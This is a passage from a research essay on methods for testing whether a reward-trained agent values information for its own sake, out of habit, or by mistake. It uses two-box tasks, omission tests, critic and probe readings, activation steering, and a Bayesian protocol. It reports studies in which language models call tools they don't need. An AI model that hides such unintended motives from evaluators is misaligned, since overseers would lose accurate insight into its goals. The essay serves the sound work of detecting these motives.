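| λ = 0.5 for any information | stops | continues | continues |
| Values only information about its reward | stops | continues | stops |
| Asks on a cue | continues | continues | continues |

An agent with a mistaken expectation of use behaves like the agent in the top row only after it has corrected the mistake.

### Noise, and asking that backfires

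Another way to disconnect asking from knowing is to let the agent ask as usual but return a random message. Suppose the message names the left box 70% of the time, as true answers did, but is unrelated to where the prize is. It is then right only 58% of the time. An agent that trusts it wins 5.8 on average, less than the 7 it would get by always opening the left box, so it has a reason to notice the change. The chance that five random messages in a row are all right is under 7%.

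An agent that wants to know where the prize is should stop paying for messages that are only noise, whether it values that knowledge for its own sake or for its use. An agent that likes unpredictable observations would keep paying, because the noise is still unpredictable. If the same messages arrived whether or not it asked, this second agent would stop asking, but an agent that asks out of habit would continue.

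In an omission test, the action prevents the outcome. Blaisdell describes a 1979 study by Holland in which a tone signalled food, but the food did not come if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats came to approach the tray anyway. This looked like an attempt to get the food, but losing the food did not stop them.

The simplest omission test gives an information-seeking agent a bonus in every trial in which it doesn't ask. Losing the bonus lowers expected reward by as much as deducting the same amount for asking, so an agent that values information for its own sake should still ask if the bonus is small enough. But an agent that always asks sees no evidence of this loss, because nothing is deducted and it never sees the bonus. The bonus should be separate from the prize in the boxes, because if asking removed the prize, it would change the answer to the agent's question.

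A more revealing test makes the answer less likely to arrive if the agent asks for it. The experimenter locks the agent's choice, pays it 0.25 to ask, and delivers the answer 10% of the time if it asks and 90% of the time if it stays silent. An instrumental agent should ask, because it has no use for the answer and gains the payment. A habitual asker will ask too. But an agent with λ = 0.5 should stay silent, since asking would lose it information worth about 0.35, which is more than the payment. A habit of asking can't explain that silence. An agent that wrongly expects to use the answer might also stay silent, so the experimenter would still have to vary the prize and the odds.

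Published studies use the term "contingency degradation" in different ways. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice got pellets at random about every 80 seconds, presses no longer produced any, and each press started 20 seconds in which no food was available. This is partly an omission test, because pressing could prevent food. An animal or agent that stops pressing under this schedule may have learned that pressing no longer works, that food now comes free, or that pressing can prevent food.

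### What the agent has to learn

As with devaluation, an agent with frozen weights can learn of the change only through its memory or context, so a policy without memory cannot pass the test, whatever its motive. An agent with memory also needs to have trained on tasks in which contingencies changed. Otherwise it may remember what happened but not have learned how to use it.

The agent's memory must last for several trials, whereas the earlier tests wiped it after each one. The experimenter should choose a new location for the prize in every trial so that old answers don't become useful again. Once the agent has experienced the new arrangement, the experimenter can save its internal state and start every test trial from that copy.

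An agent that always asks never finds out whether the answer would have arrived anyway. The experimenter therefore has to include trials in which the agent cannot ask. If answers arrive in two such trials in a row, that is strong evidence that they now come without asking, because this is 81 times as likely if unrequested answers arrive 90% of the time as if they still arrive 10% of the time.

A guaranteed prize is much harder to discover. Before the guarantee, an agent could win 70% of the time by opening the left box, even if it didn't know where the prize was. Now it always wins, so it needs 13 wins in a row to get evidence of similar strength. An experimenter who allowed the same few practice trials in both tests could mistake slow learning about the guarantee for valuing information for its own sake. If the experimenter instead makes the agent open the wrong box after a true answer and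 lets it win, the agent learns about the guarantee in a single trial.

A language model can learn of the change by reading about it. In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, participants similarly read that some vending machines were malfunctioning and sometimes released a snack at random. They still had to find out which action caused snacks to drop, and afterwards they rated how strongly each action did so. The ratings help distinguish people who had not noticed the change from people who noticed it and carried on. An experimenter can ask a model, in a copy of the conversation, how likely the answer is to arrive if nobody asks for it. If the model replies "90%" but still pays 0.25 in the original conversation, it has probably noticed the change, though it may not be using what it knows.

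An agent may also show signs of having noticed something before it stops asking. Mugan and colleagues describe rats that had settled into a fixed path through a maze. When the turns that earned food changed without warning, the rats again began to hesitate and look both ways at the junction, then gradually settled into a new path. In an artificial agent, more variable choices or longer reasoning before a purchase might be a comparable sign, but they could equally be a reaction to anything unfamiliar.

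### Longer training and a reluctance to change

No published experiment appears to have broken these links for an agent that learned from task reward alone to ask questions. The closest simulation tests lever pressing, not information seeking. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues trained an agent to choose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. This phase lasted 100 to 2,000 trials. The rewards then changed for 750 trials, during which the agent continued to learn.

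In the omission version, pressing the lever gave no reward, while leisure gave 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half, so the agent could get the large reward only by not pressing. In the version labelled contingency degradation, pressing gave no reward and leisure still gave 0.1. This is extinction in Hammond's sense, although the paper's main text describes rewards that come whether or not the agent acts.

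At the end of the 750 trials, Moskovitz and colleagues measured how likely the agent was to keep pressing. The longer it had trained in the first phase, the less it had adapted. The results closely matched those of an earlier model on the same task, which were also simulated. The researchers also report that the pattern agrees with animal data, but as with devaluation, extended training may not make animals inflexible as reliably as the theory suggests.

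The agent consists of two networks. A control network chooses the actions, and a default network learns to predict those choices while a penalty on complexity keeps it simple. The control network tries to maximise

E_π[R] − α × D_KL(π ∥ π₀)

where π is the control network's policy, π₀ is the default, R is reward, and D_KL measures how far the two policies differ. The weight α was 0.1. After a short first phase, the default has no strong preference, so the control network can change course at little penalty. After a long one, the default has also come to favour the lever, and the penalty discourages the control network from abandoning it. Removing the default network weakened the effect.

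A simple calculation shows how strong this can be. For a single choice with a fixed default, the best policy multiplies the default's odds in favour of an action by e^(d/α), where d is how much more reward that action brings than the alternative. Suppose the default presses the lever 99% of the time. In the omission version, pressing brings 0.6 less reward than leisure, so the best policy presses 20% of the time. When leisure brings a reward of only 0.1, pressing brings 0.1 less, so the best policy presses 97% of the time. In the simulation, the default also changes, so pressing can continue to fall.

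The same arithmetic applies to asking, where a habit could easily look like a taste for information in the price test. If the default is to ask 99% of the time and α is 0.1, the agent pays 0.25 for a worthless answer in 89% of trials, pays 0.50 in 40%, and almost never pays 1. Its indifference price is 0.46, very close to the 0.44 of an agent with a taste for information of λ = 0.5. A price curve for one useless fact would hardly distinguish them. Delivering the answer whether or not the agent asks would distinguish them, because only the agent with a taste for information would stop paying.

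Real training systems may contain something similar. Many methods for fine-tuning language models penalise departures from a reference model. The reference is usually a fixed earlier copy, so unlike the default network, it does not learn new behavior. If the earlier copy already tended to ask, that tendency could persist after asking stopped earning reward.

The journal version, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024), describes the division into two processes as a simplification. It justifies the default network by its benefits elsewhere. In the maze and running tasks, agents with a simplified default learned new but related tasks faster. A designer might therefore have good reason to build an agent that is slow to give up asking, without intending it to value information.

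### If training continues during the test

If an agent's weights keep changing and every question reduces its reward, further training gradually eliminates useless asking, whatever its motive, as the original training would have done if it had included useless offers. The eventual disappearance of asking is therefore no evidence about motive. Only the speed at which it disappears can be informative, and that is hard to interpret.

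Consider the simplest learner, which has a single adjustable tendency to ask and changes it in proportion to the effect on expected reward. If it asks with probability *p* and each useless question loses it *c*, an average update changes the log-odds of asking, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

−η × c × p × (1 − p)

where η is the learning rate. When *p* is close to 1, the change is tiny, because the agent hardly ever tries not asking. Falling to 50% takes about 8 times as many updates from a starting point of 99% as from 90%, and about 76 times as many from 99.9%. A long first phase could therefore slow an agent's adaptation without any default network, simply by making its choice nearly certain. This may account for some of the inflexibility that remained when Moskovitz and colleagues removed theirs.

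The formula does not include motive. For a network that only reacts to its present observation, the speed of decline may reflect only how often it asked at the start. Speed is more useful for testing agents that can anticipate the results of their actions, since they may stop asking before training has had time to remove the behavior.

Reference agents provide a scale for judging how quickly the unknown agent stops asking. They also need the same learning rate and penalty for asking as the unknown agent, and should ask about as often at the start. If necessary, the experimenter can use copies of the agents saved at the point in training where each asked 90% of the time. The agent trained with an information bonus should no longer receive it during the test, because otherwise it will have no reason to stop asking.

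Comparing two copies of the same agent during continued training removes the difference in starting points. One copy receives the answers whether or not it asks, while the other's choice is locked, so it cannot use them. Asking therefore only loses each copy the price. Suppose every information-bonus agent takes at least three times as long to stop asking with the lock as with the free answers, while no other reference agent takes even twice as long. An unknown agent that takes four times as long would then resemble the information-bonus agents. If the ranges overlap, as they might well with only a few training runs, the ratio cannot identify the agent's motive. Continued training also erases the asking behavior, so the experimenter should keep the original weights and run the frozen-weight tests on them.

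## Reading the agent's internal value estimates

The tests so far infer an agent's motive from its actions. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can also read the agent's internal predictions of its reward with and without the information.

The value estimates an experimenter can read depend on the agent's design. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a critic, which predicts future reward from the present state. A Q-network estimates a value for each available action, so the experimenter can directly compare its values for asking and for skipping. Most language models have no value output, so the experimenter has to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some quantity from the model's hidden activations (the numbers that pass between its layers).

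### Before and after the answer

Suppose the agent's choice is locked on the left box, which holds the prize of 10 with probability 0.7. Without an answer, a correct critic reads 7. If the agent learns that the prize is on the left, the value rises to 10, and if it learns that the prize is on the right, the value falls to 0. On average, the value after the answer is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the same as before. For useless information, this has to hold in general:

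V(no answer) = Σ_o P(o) × V(after answer o)

The answer can be good or bad news, but it doesn't change the average reward when the agent's choice is fixed, so correct predictions can't rise on average. When the agent is free to choose, a correct critic predicts a reward of 10 after either answer and 7 if no answer is coming, so the value of information (VoI) is 3.

If a critic in the locked task averages 7.44 after the answer, the excess of 0.44 is what an agent with λ = 0.5 would show if it valued being informed. It is therefore a candidate for terminal valuation. But several things can produce an excess, and they differ in when it appears:

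| What the critic's values reflect | Answer on its way | After "left" | After "right" | Average after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, correctly predicted | 7 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| A bonus of 0.5 per bit, received when the answer arrives | 7.44 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| An extra 0.44 for being informed | 7.44 | 10.44 | 0.44 | 7.44 |
| A belief that the lock fails 15% of the time | 7.45 | 10 | 1.50 | 7.45 |

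The second row shows the reference agent with an information bonus, whose critic learned to predict the bonus along with the task reward. Once the answer arrives, the agent has already received its bonus and the critic predicts no more. An experimenter who looked only at the value estimates after the answer would therefore miss the one agent known to value information for its own sake. The experimenter should read the critic when no answer is coming, when one is on its way, and after it arrives.

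The last two rows have almost the same average, but the mistaken agent's excess comes entirely from the answer "right". The answer "left" is no use even if the lock fails, because the agent would open the left box anyway. An agent that values being informed shows an excess after both answers. The experimenter can therefore tell these two explanations apart without changing the prize or the odds, which the price test could not do. However, a critic trained only on rewards of up to 10 may be unable to output 10.44, so training should include prizes of different sizes.

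An experimenter can save the agent's internal state just before the answer, show the agent "left" and read its value estimate, then restore the state and do the same with "right". The experimenter then averages the two estimates, weighting them by the answers' probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging over randomly drawn answers instead would take about 8,000 trials to get within 0.1 of the true average.

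### Discounting, prices and errors

If the agent discounts later rewards, values rise as the payout gets closer, whether or not the agent learns anything. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an average reward of 7 is worth 6.66 five steps ahead and 6.72 four steps ahead. The full condition is

V(s) = E[r + γ V(s′)]

where *r* is any reward received on the way from state *s* to the next state *s′*, and γ is the discount. Comparing the readings with those from a random signal at the same step removes the effect of discounting.

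The price also affects the value estimates through *r*. If the agent pays 0.25 as soon as it asks, a correct Q-network gives asking a value of 6.75 and skipping a value of 7, ignoring discounting. The critic's reading should return to 7 once the agent has paid. If the environment instead deducts the price from the final payout, the correct readings are 9.75 after "left" and −0.25 after "right", which average 6.75. An experimenter who expected an average of 7 in that case would miss an overestimate of 0.25.

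Critics also make ordinary errors. Networks often predict values that are less extreme than the true ones, and a critic that predicts 9.8 after "left" and 0.9 after "right" averages 7.13 even if it assigns no value to information for its own sake. The experimenter should check how well the critic predicts rewards of 10 and 0 when the agent learns of them in some other way, such as seeing inside the box. Comparing critics trained from different seeds helps to expose random errors, but not errors that the training conditions cause in all of them.

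### What the critic predicts and what the policy pursues

A critic trained on extrinsic reward learns to predict how much of that reward the policy will earn, not what the policy pursues. Suppose a policy buys the useless fact for 0.25 because training gave it a preference for information for its own sake. An accurate critic estimates 6.75 just before the purchase and 7 just after it. Both estimates are correct, but neither reflects the preference, so a correct 7 does not show that the policy lacks it.

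The critic usually plays no part in choosing actions once training ends, but its errors can affect the policy during training. Suppose the critic overvalues informed states by 0.44 and the information is priced at 0.25. If the algorithm scores the purchase using the critic's estimate for the next state, without waiting for the final reward, the purchase looks 0.19 better than expected. The algorithm then makes the purchase more likely, although it lowers the agent's reward. Later training may correct the critic before it corrects the policy, so saving copies of both throughout training is useful.

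A Q-network agent that always takes the action with the highest value cannot have this mismatch between its values and its policy. When it buys the fact, its value for asking must be higher than its value for skipping. The readings show how much higher, but not whether the difference comes from a false prediction about the lock or from something more like a taste for information.

### Values carried over from training

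If the agent's choice was always free in training, every informed state led to a prize of 10, so the critic or Q-network may still assign informed states a value close to 10 when the agent first encounters a lock. The excess could then be as high as 3, the full VoI in training.

On one reading, this is an error. The number is a false prediction of task reward, and experience with locks would correct it. The agent mistakenly expects to use the information, even if the network contains no explicit belief that the lock might fail.

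The other reading is that terminal valuation might begin this way. The agent first valued information because it led to the prize, but the network may now store only the value, not the reason for it. If that stored value makes the agent give up reward whenever information is available, it acts much like a preference for information. Marklund and colleagues studied a reward function that rewarded agents for being in promising positions. Here, a value estimate would have the same effect even with a faultless reward function.

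Extra value that an agent carries over to the answer on its first locked trial does not show that it values information for its own sake, because it has had no chance to learn that the answer is useless there. The experimenter can let an agent with memory see the results of many locked trials, with and without the answer. If the extra value disappears and the agent stops buying the answer, the extra value was an error. If the extra value disappears but the agent keeps buying, the purchases have some other cause, such as habit. The results support terminal valuation only if both the extra value and the purchases persist in an agent that otherwise treats the lock as real, for instance by never paying to press the dead "switch" button.

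No published study appears to have run this before-and-after test on an agent trained only on task reward.

### Separating information from good news

Neuroscientists have tried to record the two kinds of value separately in people. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, measured electrical activity at the scalp in 23 people playing the lottery with five cards described earlier. For each card, they calculated two quantities:

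reward prediction error = 20 × (chance of winning after the card − chance before it)

information prediction error = information gained − information expected

The 20 is the prize in cents. Suppose the first card is black, which raises the chance of winning to 0.69. A second black card raises it to 0.875 and provides 0.35 bits, compared with an average of 0.12 for a second card, so the reward error and the information error are both positive. If the first card is red, a black second card raises the chance of winning by the same amount, but only back to one half, which leaves the person less certain than before. The reward error is still positive, but the information error is negative. Because red and black are always equally likely, the two errors are independent across the task.

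Brydevall and colleagues looked at the feedback-related negativity, a change in voltage 200 to 350 milliseconds after an event. Many researchers link this change to reward prediction errors. The voltage was lower after cards with bad news (3.08) than after cards with good news (4.49). It was also lower after cards that gave less information than expected (2.80) than after cards that gave more (4.94). These comparisons used only the 15 participants with enough trials of each kind.

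As a check, Brydevall and colleagues calculated the same two errors for the random cards as if they had been informative. The false reward errors had no effect on the voltage, but the false information errors had a small one (p = 0.046). People may have followed the colours out of routine or been learning how often each colour came up. An experimenter who finds an apparent information signal in a network should also look for it after random messages.

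Brydevall and colleagues conclude that even their main result fits two explanations. Information may be rewarding in itself. Or people may enjoy looking forward to a win and dread a loss, and a surprising card may strengthen these feelings, which would produce the same pattern even if people placed no separate value on information.

Analyses that ignore the correlation between reward and information can make separate value systems appear to overlap. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2022), in *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, simulated an agent that calculated reward and information in two separate systems. When they tested each quantity on its own, both systems seemed to respond to both quantities. This apparent overlap disappeared once they removed from each quantity the part that the other could predict.

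Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found the same pattern in brain scans of 20 people choosing among three decks of cards. Two regions at the front of the brain each appeared to track both reward and information. After the correction, one tracked only reward and the other only information. They also calculated the information's value for later choices. The region that tracked information still responded to information gain after they removed the part of its response that this value could explain. With 20 participants, though, the failure to detect a remaining overlap is weak evidence that there is none.

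A probe trained to read information gain might be reading VoI instead if the prize stays the same and only the odds vary, because the two quantities then rise and fall together. Statistical correction helps less when they are this closely related, because little of either remains after it. The probe's training trials, like the agent's, should therefore vary the prize as well as the odds.

### Value probes in language models

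Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe that works much like a critic in reinforcement learning. While a language model solves a problem, the probe uses the model's activations to predict the chance that the final answer will be correct. As with many critics, its training partly adjusts each prediction towards the next one. The probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons, as from all of them.

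They then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. Averaged across four layers of a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero reduced it only to 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer had little effect on recall of facts. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

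Xu and colleagues describe this causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply be ones with large activations. The damage to reasoning also complicates a test of motive, because a model that can no longer work through a problem may stop asking questions regardless of how much it valued the information.

The probe has the same main limit as the critic, which is that it predicts success and not what the model pursues. Researchers could still use it for a before-and-after test in a text version of the two-box task. Elsewhere in their study, Xu and colleagues estimate the value at a given point by letting the model continue from it many times and averaging the results. Comparing the probe's reading with such an average would show whether an excess is in the probe's predictions or in the reward the model earns.

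### When a model calls a tool it doesn't need

Other probes try to predict whether a model needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 tool-use environments with tasks ranging from trivial sums to questions about invented facts. They had each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Then they trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict this label from the activations just before the model began its answer.

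On 2,250 new tasks, the probe ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89–96% of the time, depending on which of six models it read. Yet the models called tools freely, with Llama-3.3-70B making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues used the probe to begin each response with a sentence on whether a tool was needed, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average, though Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% at one setting.

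Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter label, counting a problem as needing no tool only if the model solved it without one in all ten attempts. By this standard, Qwen3-8B called a calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of arithmetic problems. Llama-3.2-3B mostly made the opposite mistake, failing to call a calculator it needed on 39.0% of them.

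Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed but the model did the opposite, often when the probe was very confident. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the two probes also relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

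The model calls a tool even when its activations show that the tool is unnecessary, which weakens the version of the mistaken-expectation explanation in which the model has no information about this. But the model may still mistakenly expect the tool to be useful. The experimenter trained the probe on the correct labels, so the probe may have learned something that the model never uses. Long numbers make arithmetic hard, for example, and a probe could learn to detect long numbers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such surface cues. The model may also contain the right information in one place while the part that decides on the call uses a wrong estimate. A habit of calling any available tool fits the results at least as well, and neither study gives evidence that the model values information for its own sake.

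A model can also need help when the information on offer is useless. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers needs a tool, but a weather report won't help it. A probe trained on Sun and colleagues' labels could correctly detect this need, and an experimenter could misread the result as a sign that the model expects the weather report to help. For tests with useless information, the experimenter should train the probe on matched examples that pair the same question with a helpful tool in one case and an irrelevant tool in the other.

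### Values inferred from choices

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, combined probes of an agent's beliefs with values inferred from its actions. They studied 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 version of the key-and-door task that Arghal and colleagues used. They used probes to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then used a separate model to infer which values of the possible next states would best explain the agent's moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

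From these beliefs and values, they calculate how far each move falls short of the best move in the true state, and split the shortfall in two:

R = max_a E_s[g(s, a)] − E_s[g(s, chosen action)]

I = E_s[max_a g(s, a)] − max_a E_s[g(s, a)]

g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and the averages are over the states possible under the beliefs the probes decode. R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not choosing the best action given those beliefs. I, the value of learning the true state before acting, is given by the VoI formula applied to perfect information. If an agent in the two-box task chooses to open the right-hand box without asking, it earns 3 on average, so R is 7 − 3 = 4 and I is 10 − 7 = 3.

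The researchers compared the move that the agent made when forced to act at once with its move after reasoning:

| Average per decision | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New states, before reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

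The belief probes were not trained on the new states. After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its estimated beliefs more closely, although those beliefs were less precise. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked.

The agent had the whole grid in its prompt at every step, so the rise in I does not mean that it had more reason to look for information. The uncertainty is in the probes' reading of the activations. The probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after. The inferred values are also rough. In new states, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from.

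Inferring an agent's values from its purchases of information can hide its motive for buying. If the agent often buys useless facts, the inferred values can account for those purchases by being high for informed states, and the belief-action gap would then be small whatever the reason for buying. The experimenter should instead infer the values from trials that offer no information, and use them to calculate what each fact should be worth to the agent. If the agent still pays 0.25 for a fact whose I is close to zero, its purchases don't follow from the values that explain its other choices.

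### Changing the quantity to see whether asking changes

A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the agent's choice depends on it. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to change the probed quantity inside the network and see whether the agent asks for information more or less often.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) took this step with the decision to call a tool. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first kind and replied in text to the second. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector". Adding this vector to the activations made the model call a tool, and subtracting it stopped the call, including in requests to search the web, query a database or send an email.

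In longer customer-service conversations, adding the vector produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same size changed the decision at most 1.5% of the time.

Gong and colleagues also found that the standard text around a request can trigger a tool call. When that text explained how to format a tool call but described no tools, the probability of a call was close to 1 for both neutral requests and requests for discussion. This looks much like asking in response to a cue, so an experimenter testing a language model for habits could begin by removing or rewording the formatting instructions.

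The tool-call vector controls whether the model calls a tool, not how much it values the result. Adding it would make an agent ask more, whatever its motive. Other work on steering has the same limitation for this purpose. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports control in both directions over tool use in five models, though the activations showed no simple structure that would explain it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports changing which tool a model calls, with success on 56–78% of the tool pairs tested.

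To test an agent's motive, an experimenter has to change something that should affect its behavior under some motives but not others. In a two-box agent, the experimenter could look for the activations that represent the lock and strengthen them. If the agent then stops buying the useless fact, it was probably buying because it doubted the lock. A second change could make the network represent the prize's location as already known. This should stop every agent except a habitual asker, just as supplying the answer in advance should. Subtracting 0.44 from a Q-network's value for asking would not reveal the motive, because the agent chooses by comparing those values, so lowering one can change the choice whatever the motive. Editing a separate critic would not help either, since the policy doesn't use it to choose actions.

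Each change needs controls. A random change of the same size should have little effect on asking. After the targeted change, the agent should still prefer a reward of 7 to one of 6.75 and still buy useful facts. If lowering the represented value of being informed by 0.2 also lowers the agent's indifference price by about 0.2, the agent is probably using that value when it decides what to pay.

When a model reasons before acting, a change made late in its reasoning may come after the decision, and its stated reason for asking may be a justification produced afterwards. Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's preferred move had typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies tool-call decisions that a model encodes before it starts reasoning, and examines how changing that signal alters the reasoning that follows.

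A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues could read how decided the agent was from its activations, but pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Adding a sentence to the agent's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct worked far better. This switched the agent's preferred move every time when it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. The researchers note that the agent may still use the information they could read, in a form that their changes to the activations did not reach.

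## Combining the tests and judging the result

The four explanations are easier to tell apart by their whole pattern of predictions than by any single prediction. The table gives those predictions for the two-box task, where a prize of 10 is in the left box with probability 0.7. The terminal agent has λ = 0.5, the habitual agent asks whenever a cue appears, whatever the price, and the mistaken agent believes that a lock fails one time in ten.

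| Test | Instrumental | Terminal | Habitual | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fact, price 1 | buys | buys | buys | buys |
| Useless fact (choice locked), price 0.25 | refuses | buys | buys | buys |
| Same, after the agent has seen many locks hold | refuses | buys | buys | refuses, if its belief is weak |
| Useless fact, prize of 100, price 2 | refuses | refuses | buys | buys |
| Matched useful and useless facts, at several odds and prizes | buys only the useful one | demand for the useless one follows its bits | buys both equally | demand for the useless one follows what it would be worth if usable |
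| Prize worthless, price 0.25 in another currency | refuses | buys | buys | refuses |
| Answer already supplied, or arriving anyway, price 0.25 | refuses | refuses | buys | refuses |
| Average value estimate after a useless answer (7 is correct) | 7 | above 7, after either answer | 7 | above 7, only after "right" |

The last row is the least dependable, because a taste for information need not appear in the value estimates at all.

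Two yes-or-no tests have four possible pairs of results, just enough to distinguish four explanations. Only one pair of the purchase tests does this. The first test offers a useless fact at a price of 2 when the prize is 100, and the second offers a fact about a worthless prize at 0.25. An instrumental agent refuses both offers, a habitual agent accepts both, a mistaken agent accepts only the first, and a terminal agent accepts only the second.

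I would not rely on this pair of tests. A habitual agent that is somewhat sensitive to price would refuse to pay 2 and so look like a terminal agent. Every pair of results also matches some explanation, so even an agent that chose at random would get a label.

Three tests at a price of 0.25 are safer: the useless fact, the worthless prize and the answer already supplied. An instrumental agent refuses all three offers, a mistaken agent accepts only the first, a terminal agent accepts the first two, and a habitual agent accepts all three. The other four patterns match none of these explanations. For example, an agent that refuses the useless fact but buys facts about a worthless prize has probably misunderstood something.

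### A complete protocol

Suppose a designer has trained a small recurrent network on the two-box task using only task reward. The prize is in blue tokens, and the agent pays for information in green ones. In training, it was offered information at many different prices and odds, but only when it was free to choose and the prize had value. It also saw locked trials and trials with worthless blue tokens, but neither kind included offers.

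The experimenter trains 30 such agents from different seeds, plus ten reference agents for each explanation with the same architecture. If none of the 30 showed a taste for information, this training could still produce one in up to about 10% of runs, at 95% confidence. The weights stay frozen and the memory starts empty in every trial, so no test can affect the next one. The order of the steps only saves work:

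1. Check competence. The agent should take 7 over 6.75, leave the dead "switch" button alone, and buy useful facts sensibly at prices it never met in training. An agent that gets fewer than 95% of these trials right receives no verdict.
2. Sell the useless fact for 0.25 in 200 locked trials, with a random signal on sale at the same price ("Offering information that cannot change the decision").
3. Make the blue tokens worthless, confirm that the agent will not give up even 0.1 of a green token for a guaranteed prize, and sell the fact for 0.25 in 200 trials ("Making the reward or the information worthless").
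4. Restore the tokens' value, show the agent the answer, and offer to sell it the same answer in 200 trials.
5. If the agent paid in step 2, measure its indifference price in all three tests, then vary the prize, the odds and the number of bits ("Raising the price of information"). Deliver answers whether or not it asks ("Breaking the links between asking, knowing and reward"), and compare its value estimates with and without the answer ("Reading the agent's internal value estimates").

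A network that always takes the option it scores highest gives the same response to the same input, so 200 copies of one offer would count as one observation. The trials should therefore vary the colours and positions of the boxes, as well as the odds, which can range from 0.6 to 0.7. Over that range, the useless fact is worth at least 0.30 to the mistaken reference agent and at least 0.44 to the terminal one, so both should still buy it.

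The experimenter writes down the decision rules before testing any of the 30 agents. An agent "pays" if it accepts at least 60% of the offers and "refuses" if it accepts at most 40%. A rate in between is unclear. If the offers are independent, an agent with a true acceptance rate of 50% would be labeled as paying or refusing by chance in about 0.6% of runs. In step 2, the agent must also refuse the random signal.

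A second rule applies to the group. The test must give the terminal label to at least nine of the ten terminal reference agents and to none of the other 30 reference agents. If it fails, the experimenter has to repair it. If it passes and at least seven of the 30 unknown agents get the terminal label, the experimenter concludes that this training can produce a taste for information. A test that wrongly gave the terminal label to 9.5% of agents, about the highest error rate consistent with 30 correct labels, would give seven or more false labels among the 30 unknown agents only about 2% of the time.

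This protocol follows much the same logic as a standard that Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* for claims that a machine shares a psychological process with people. They ask for a comparison with an otherwise identical copy of the machine that lacks the history in question, a separate test to exclude each alternative explanation, and an intervention for which the rival theories predict different outcomes. They applied the standard to 43 studies that use psychiatric terms for machines or induce comparable states in them. Only three tested rival theories against each other, and none of the three was conclusive.

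I found no published study that runs several of the tests in the table on one agent trained only on task reward. The closest is a simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues, which used one network design for several tasks about habits and planning but trained it separately for each. In a navigation task, when they deleted the control network and left only the default, the agent ignored the cue for its current goal and went to the destination it had visited most often. None of the tasks let the agent give up reward to get information, and the training objective penalised complexity as well as rewarding success. Schulz and Scheuber set out what two theories predict for a devaluation test on an AI agent, but have not run the test.

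### From three results to a probability

The labels treat each result as certain, whereas Bayes' rule allows for error. It multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the observed results under that explanation (the likelihood), then rescales the four products to add up to 100%.

Suppose an agent pays for useless information, still pays after the prize becomes worthless, and stops when it already has the answer. Starting from equal priors, the calculation runs as follows:

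| | Instrumental | Terminal | Habitual | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of paying for useless information | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this result | 1.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |
| Likelihood of paying when the prize is worthless | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after two results | 0.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.7% |
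| Likelihood of stopping when given the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after three results | 0.3% | 83.2% | 9.2% | 7.3% |

The first result counts against only one explanation. The second nearly rules out the mistaken agent, and the third distinguishes the terminal agent from the habitual one.

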